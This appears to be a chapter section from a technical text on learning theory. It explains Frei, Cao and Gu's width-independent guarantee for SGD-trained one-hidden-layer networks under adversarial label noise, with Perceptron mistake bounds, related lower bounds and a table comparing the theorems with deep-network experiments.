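Talwar's theorem and its extensions cover linear classifiers. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer, including networks wide enough to fit any labels. The network trains with plain SGD in a single pass over data whose labels an adversary may have flipped. At some point during training, its error is at most about the square root of the best linear classifier's error. Neither this bound nor the number of steps depends on the network's width, which makes this the clearest theorem supporting the dynamics view.

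### The best linear classifier as a yardstick

OPT is the lowest error that any linear classifier with its boundary through the origin can reach on the noisy labels. If a linear rule produced the labels and an opponent then flipped 1% of them, OPT is at most 1%. The network's error is also measured against the noisy labels, so its error on the true labels can exceed this by at most the flip rate.

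The network computes

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with σ(z) = max(αz, z)

The function σ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope α, such as 0.1. The network has m neurons. Each output weight aⱼ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and SGD trains only the vectors wⱼ. Each step uses one new example and the cross-entropy loss.

Talwar requires a margin that contains almost no examples. Frei, Cao and Gu instead use a soft margin, a function φ(γ) that gives the share of inputs within a distance γ of the best linear boundary. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, about 8% are within 0.1 of the boundary and 0.8% within 0.01.

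Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the error is

φ(γ) + OPT/γ

for any choice of γ. The first term gives up on the examples close to the boundary. The second is the cost of the wrong labels, since a mislabeled example at a distance of about 1 can pull 1/γ times as hard as a correct one at distance γ. If φ(γ) is about γ and OPT is 1%, the two terms trade off like this:

| γ | Examples near the boundary | Cost of wrong labels | Total |
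|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 100% | 101% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 52% |

The best choice is γ = √OPT, which makes each term equal to √OPT, or 10% here. If no examples lie within 0.5 of the boundary, the first term disappears and the bound falls to 2%.

### The Perceptron argument

The proof extends an argument about the Perceptron, a linear classifier from 1958 that learns from one example at a time. If it misclassifies an input x with label y, it adds yx to its weights w, and otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose that every input has length at most R and that a unit vector v separates the classes with margin γ. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the Perceptron then makes at most R²/γ² mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short version of the proof:

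1. Each mistake raises w·v by at least γ, so after M mistakes w·v is at least Mγ.
2. Each mistake adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because w and yx don't point the same way when the prediction is wrong. The length is therefore at most R√M.
3. Since w·v can't exceed the length of w, Mγ is at most R√M, and M is at most R²/γ².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the bound holds for any sequence of separable examples and doesn't depend on the dimension.

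When some labels are wrong, there may be no separating vector. The number of mistakes is then at most

(R/γ + √L)²

where L is the total hinge loss of any chosen unit vector u, counting max(0, 1 − y u·x/γ) for each example on which the Perceptron made a mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, with R and γ as before. A wrong label adds 2 to L if its input lies at the margin and 11 if it lies as far away as possible. The Perceptron therefore makes at most about 580 mistakes in the first case and 1,860 in the second. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes the general pattern: the mistakes exceed the competitor's total loss by at most about the square root of that loss. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives similar bounds for more than two classes and notes that, unlike Novikoff's constant, they grow with the number of examples.

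These bounds hold for every data order, but they limit only the number of mistakes made during training, so they don't protect the final classifier from wrong labels at the end. Suppose every input is 1, the first 9,998 labels are correct (+1) and the last two are wrong (−1). The Perceptron starts at w = 0, counts a score of zero as a mistake, and moves to w = 1 on the first example. It makes no further mistakes until the last two labels move w to 0 and then to −1. It has made only three mistakes, but it now gets every true label wrong. In the one-weight SGD model, the same reversal took 69 wrong labels. The Perceptron is more fragile because it stops updating on correct labels once it predicts them.

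A common remedy is to keep the earlier classifiers and either pick one or let them vote. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a rule that scores each classifier by its mistakes on the examples that came after it, with a penalty if there were few such examples. In the example, this rule picks w = 1. If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, then with high probability the chosen classifier's error is at most the average number of mistakes per example plus a term that shrinks like √(log T/T) for T examples. An opponent who controls the order can break this guarantee by corrupting the examples used to score the earlier classifiers.

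### Why the width cancels

Frei, Cao and Gu apply the same argument to a network by replacing w·v with H, the inner product between all the network's weights and an ideal set of weights. In the ideal set, each neuron's weight vector has length 1/√m and points along v if the neuron's output weight is positive, or along −v if it is negative.

A correctly labeled example at least γ from the boundary raises H by at least ηαγ times its weight in the gradient, where η is the step size. Each neuron contributes its slope, which is between α and 1, multiplied by 1/√m for its output weight and another 1/√m for its ideal vector. The contributions of all m neurons add up to a number between α and 1, however large m is. The leaky slope keeps this sum above zero, whereas an ordinary ReLU can have a slope of zero and pass on no gradient.

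Wrong labels can lower H, but only by a limited amount, because no example's gradient weight exceeds 1. As long as the average gradient weight is well above φ(γ) + OPT/γ, H rises in proportion to the number of steps. The length of the network's weights grows only like the square root of the number of steps, and H can't exceed that length. For example, if H rose by 0.001 per step and the length were 0.1√t, H would reach the length at step 10,000, so the average gradient weight must have dropped to the threshold by then. Under cross-entropy, every misclassified example has a gradient weight of at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the average weight.

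This proof is consistent with the account in which wrong labels supply a growing share of the gradient. If OPT is 1%, the examples that the best linear classifier gets wrong can supply at most a tenth of the gradient weight when the average weight is 0.10, and up to half when the average falls to 0.02. The proof guarantees progress only while the average weight is high.

With γ = √OPT, the theorem requires on the order of 1/(η·OPT²) steps, or 10,000/η when OPT is 1%. (The corollary for this case states a looser 1/OPT³.) The step size η can be at most one over the average squared length of the inputs, so for inputs with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, the required number of steps grows in proportion to d. Training can start from any weights but takes longer when they are large. Width can therefore affect the number of steps indirectly, if a wider network starts with a greater total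 weight.

### A loose bound and a linear yardstick

The 10% figure leaves out large constants. For Gaussian inputs and a slope of 0.1, the full bound is above 100% when OPT is 1%, and falls below 50% only when OPT is below about three in a million.

Actual networks did much better than the guarantee. Frei, Cao and Gu drew points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centered 3 units to the left and right of the vertical axis, and removed those within 0.5 of the axis. They flipped every label in a wider band around the axis and a random 10% of the labels outside it. When OPT is 25%, its square root is 50%, which is no better than guessing, but a network with 1,000 neurons had an error of almost exactly 25%. The network matched the best linear classifier for OPT up to 30% and slightly beat it beyond that. Increasing the width to 100,000 or training for 100 epochs on the same data made no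 visible difference.

The network's lack of bias terms partly explains this result. Without them, doubling an input doubles the network's score, so the predicted class depends only on the input's direction from the origin. A vertical band covers nearly every direction, so extra neurons can't help the network distinguish the band from the rest of the inputs. On another dataset, where the class did depend on direction, the network clearly outperformed the best linear classifier.

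With trainable biases and output weights added, the network could learn the band, but whether it did depended on its starting weights. It learned the band when their variance was 1/m, but its boundary stayed straight when the variance was 1/m⁴. This supports the dynamics view, since only the starting weights differed.

Whether learning the band is good depends on which labels count as true. These are the errors at an OPT of 25%:

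| Boundary | Disagreement with noisy labels | Disagreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25% | 0% |
| Straight line, with predictions reversed in the band | 8% | 17% |

Frei, Cao and Gu treat the second classifier as the ideal because they measure accuracy on noisy labels. If the flipped labels are mistakes, the straight line is better, because the second classifier has learned a structured error, as did the networks that learned to call whales "fish".

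The square root in the bound reflects a real limit on minimizing cross-entropy, not just a weakness of the proof. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, constructed a two-dimensional dataset on which the linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy has an error of at least √OPT/(60π). The wrong labels lie in two small squares away from the boundary and keep the norm of θ small, so correct examples near the boundary retain substantial gradient weight. Many of those examples lie on one side of the boundary at one end and on the other side at the other end, so they tilt it. Training longer can't help, because this classifier already minimizes the loss. However, the lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about one in 36,000, so it is of little use at ordinary noise rates.

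The dataset's density changes abruptly. Ji and colleagues prove that if the density changes smoothly with direction, the error is at most of order OPT·log(1/OPT), which is 4.6% when OPT is 1%, ignoring constant factors. A second training phase that resembles the Perceptron achieves an error bound of the same order without requiring smoothness. Reaching OPT exactly is harder, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes strong computational barriers even for Gaussian inputs.

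### A good step, but perhaps not the last one

Frei, Cao and Gu guarantee a low expected error at some step, which may not be the last. One can save the network at intervals and keep the version with the lowest error on held-out examples. The held-out labels can be noisy too, because the theorem measures error on noisy labels. The researchers chose the network this way in their experiments, checking it every 100 steps on 10,000 held-out examples, so the experiments don't test the final network either.

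The theorem also assumes that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. The opponent can choose how often to flip the label of each kind of input, but not when those examples arrive, so it can't concentrate the corruption at the end of training. If all the wrong labels did come last, training could produce a good network just before them and still end with a bad one.

The theorem covers training with a single pass over the data, in which even a network that could fit any labels never revisits a mislabeled example. It therefore doesn't show that SGD would resist memorizing wrong labels over repeated passes.

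Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, address that case. They train a similar network of any width with full-batch gradient descent until it fits every label, including a small constant fraction that an opponent has flipped. Its disagreement with new noisy labels is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd))

where η is now the noise rate, n the number of examples, ‖μ‖ the distance of each cluster's center from the origin, d the dimension and C a constant. Compared with Chatterji and Long's bound for linear classifiers, the exponent has an extra factor of n. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, ‖μ‖² therefore has to be well above 100 instead of 1,000.

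As in the linear case, no example's gradient weight ever exceeds another's by more than a constant factor. If 5% of labels were wrong and the factor were 3, the wrong labels' gradient share could never exceed 14%. But for a leaky slope of 0.1, the factor in the proof is more than 1,600, so the theorem covers only very low noise rates.

To allow repeated training, the guarantee requires the data's dimension to exceed about n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is about 27 billion dimensions, while each image has 3,072 pixel values. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett leave open whether the result holds when there are more examples than dimensions. The best boundary in their data is also linear. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023), a later extension, notes that its proof works in settings where the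 network learns a linear boundary, even though the network itself isn't linear.

### The guarantees beside the experiments

Deep networks seem to be close to linear early in training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier could explain almost all of a network's improvement in the first epochs. The network also retained what this linear classifier had learned, even after reaching zero training error. This is the closest match to Frei, Cao and Gu's theorem, although it concerns what networks learn in general and doesn't test the effect of wrong labels.

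The table sets the main guarantees beside the closest findings in deep networks:

| Guarantee | Model | Noise | What it bounds | Role of time or order | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (Mohri and Rostamizadeh) | Linear, one example at a time | Any wrong labels | Total mistakes during training | Any order, but the final classifier can be bad | Mislabeling in the last federated round lowers final recall |
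| Talwar | Linear, hinge loss | Adversarial flips | Error on clean examples at the minimum | None | Image classifiers learn from mostly random labels (Rolnick and colleagues) |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear, cross-entropy | Random flips | Predictions on mislabeled training examples | True classes first, wrong labels later | A 34-layer network learns in the same order |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer, clustered inputs | A limited share of each cluster | Predictions on training examples at the stopping time | Early stopping works | Early in training, a digit classifier gives most mislabeled images their true class |
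| Frei, Cao and Gu | One hidden layer, any width, one pass | Adversarial flips | Error relative to the best linear classifier | Good at some step, with examples in random order | Early progress is almost entirely linear |
| Han and colleagues | Small convolutional network | Random flips | Test error early and at convergence | Late training does harm | VGG learns in the same order, but larger deep networks show little late harm |
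| Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett | One hidden layer, any width, many dimensions | Adversarial flips | Test error after fitting every label | Fitting wrong labels does little harm | Large, deep image classifiers fit random labels with little harm |
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová | Kernel | Random labels | Exact test error at every time | Late harm depends on the kernel | Late harm depends on depth and size |

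The theory usually underestimates how much label noise a classifier can tolerate. Many of the proofs hold only when a small fraction of labels are wrong, while image classifiers can learn when random labels far outnumber guaranteed correct ones. This is partly because the theorems for adversarial noise have to cover the worst possible choice of flips, while the image experiments mostly used random ones. The theories of Han and colleagues and of Montanari and Urbani also predict harm late in training that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not see in large, deep classifiers.

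None of the network guarantees in the table covers the case where an opponent chooses the data order. The Perceptron bound does, but it doesn't apply to the final classifier. So no theorem for networks matches the experiments that placed corrupted examples at different points in training. Those experiments can be compared only with simpler models, such as the one with a single weight.

The guarantees also don't explain why a bad start can do lasting harm. Frei, Cao and Gu's theorem allows any starting weights, including those left by training on random labels, yet Shengchao Liu and colleagues' networks did not recover from such a start with plain SGD. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes a supply of new examples, whereas those networks stopped changing once they had fitted a fixed dataset. The theorem also guarantees only an error close to that of a linear classifier,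 and an image classifier harmed by a bad start may already do better than that.

Photographs violate the assumptions in another way. OPT includes every error that the best linear classifier makes, even when all the labels are right. If that classifier, working on raw pixels, got 25% of cats and dogs wrong with no labels flipped, the square-root bound would already be 50%. Guarantees that require most labels in every cluster to be correct also don't apply to cases like the leather jackets, which were mostly mislabeled.

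Some robustness may not depend on gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (2026) analyzes networks drawn at random, without gradient training, from all those that fit the training data to within a tolerance. If a much smaller network can approximate the true function, the random network's error on new inputs is bounded with high probability, even after an adversary shifts any subset of the labels by a limited amount. With a constant level of noise, fitting the labels leaves some lasting error but doesn't ruin the predictions. The result applies to numerical labels, not classes. It challenges the dynamics view because the networks have no training path. It doesn't support the capacity view either, because the bound depends on the size of the smallest network that can approximate the true function, and the network fitting the data can be far larger.
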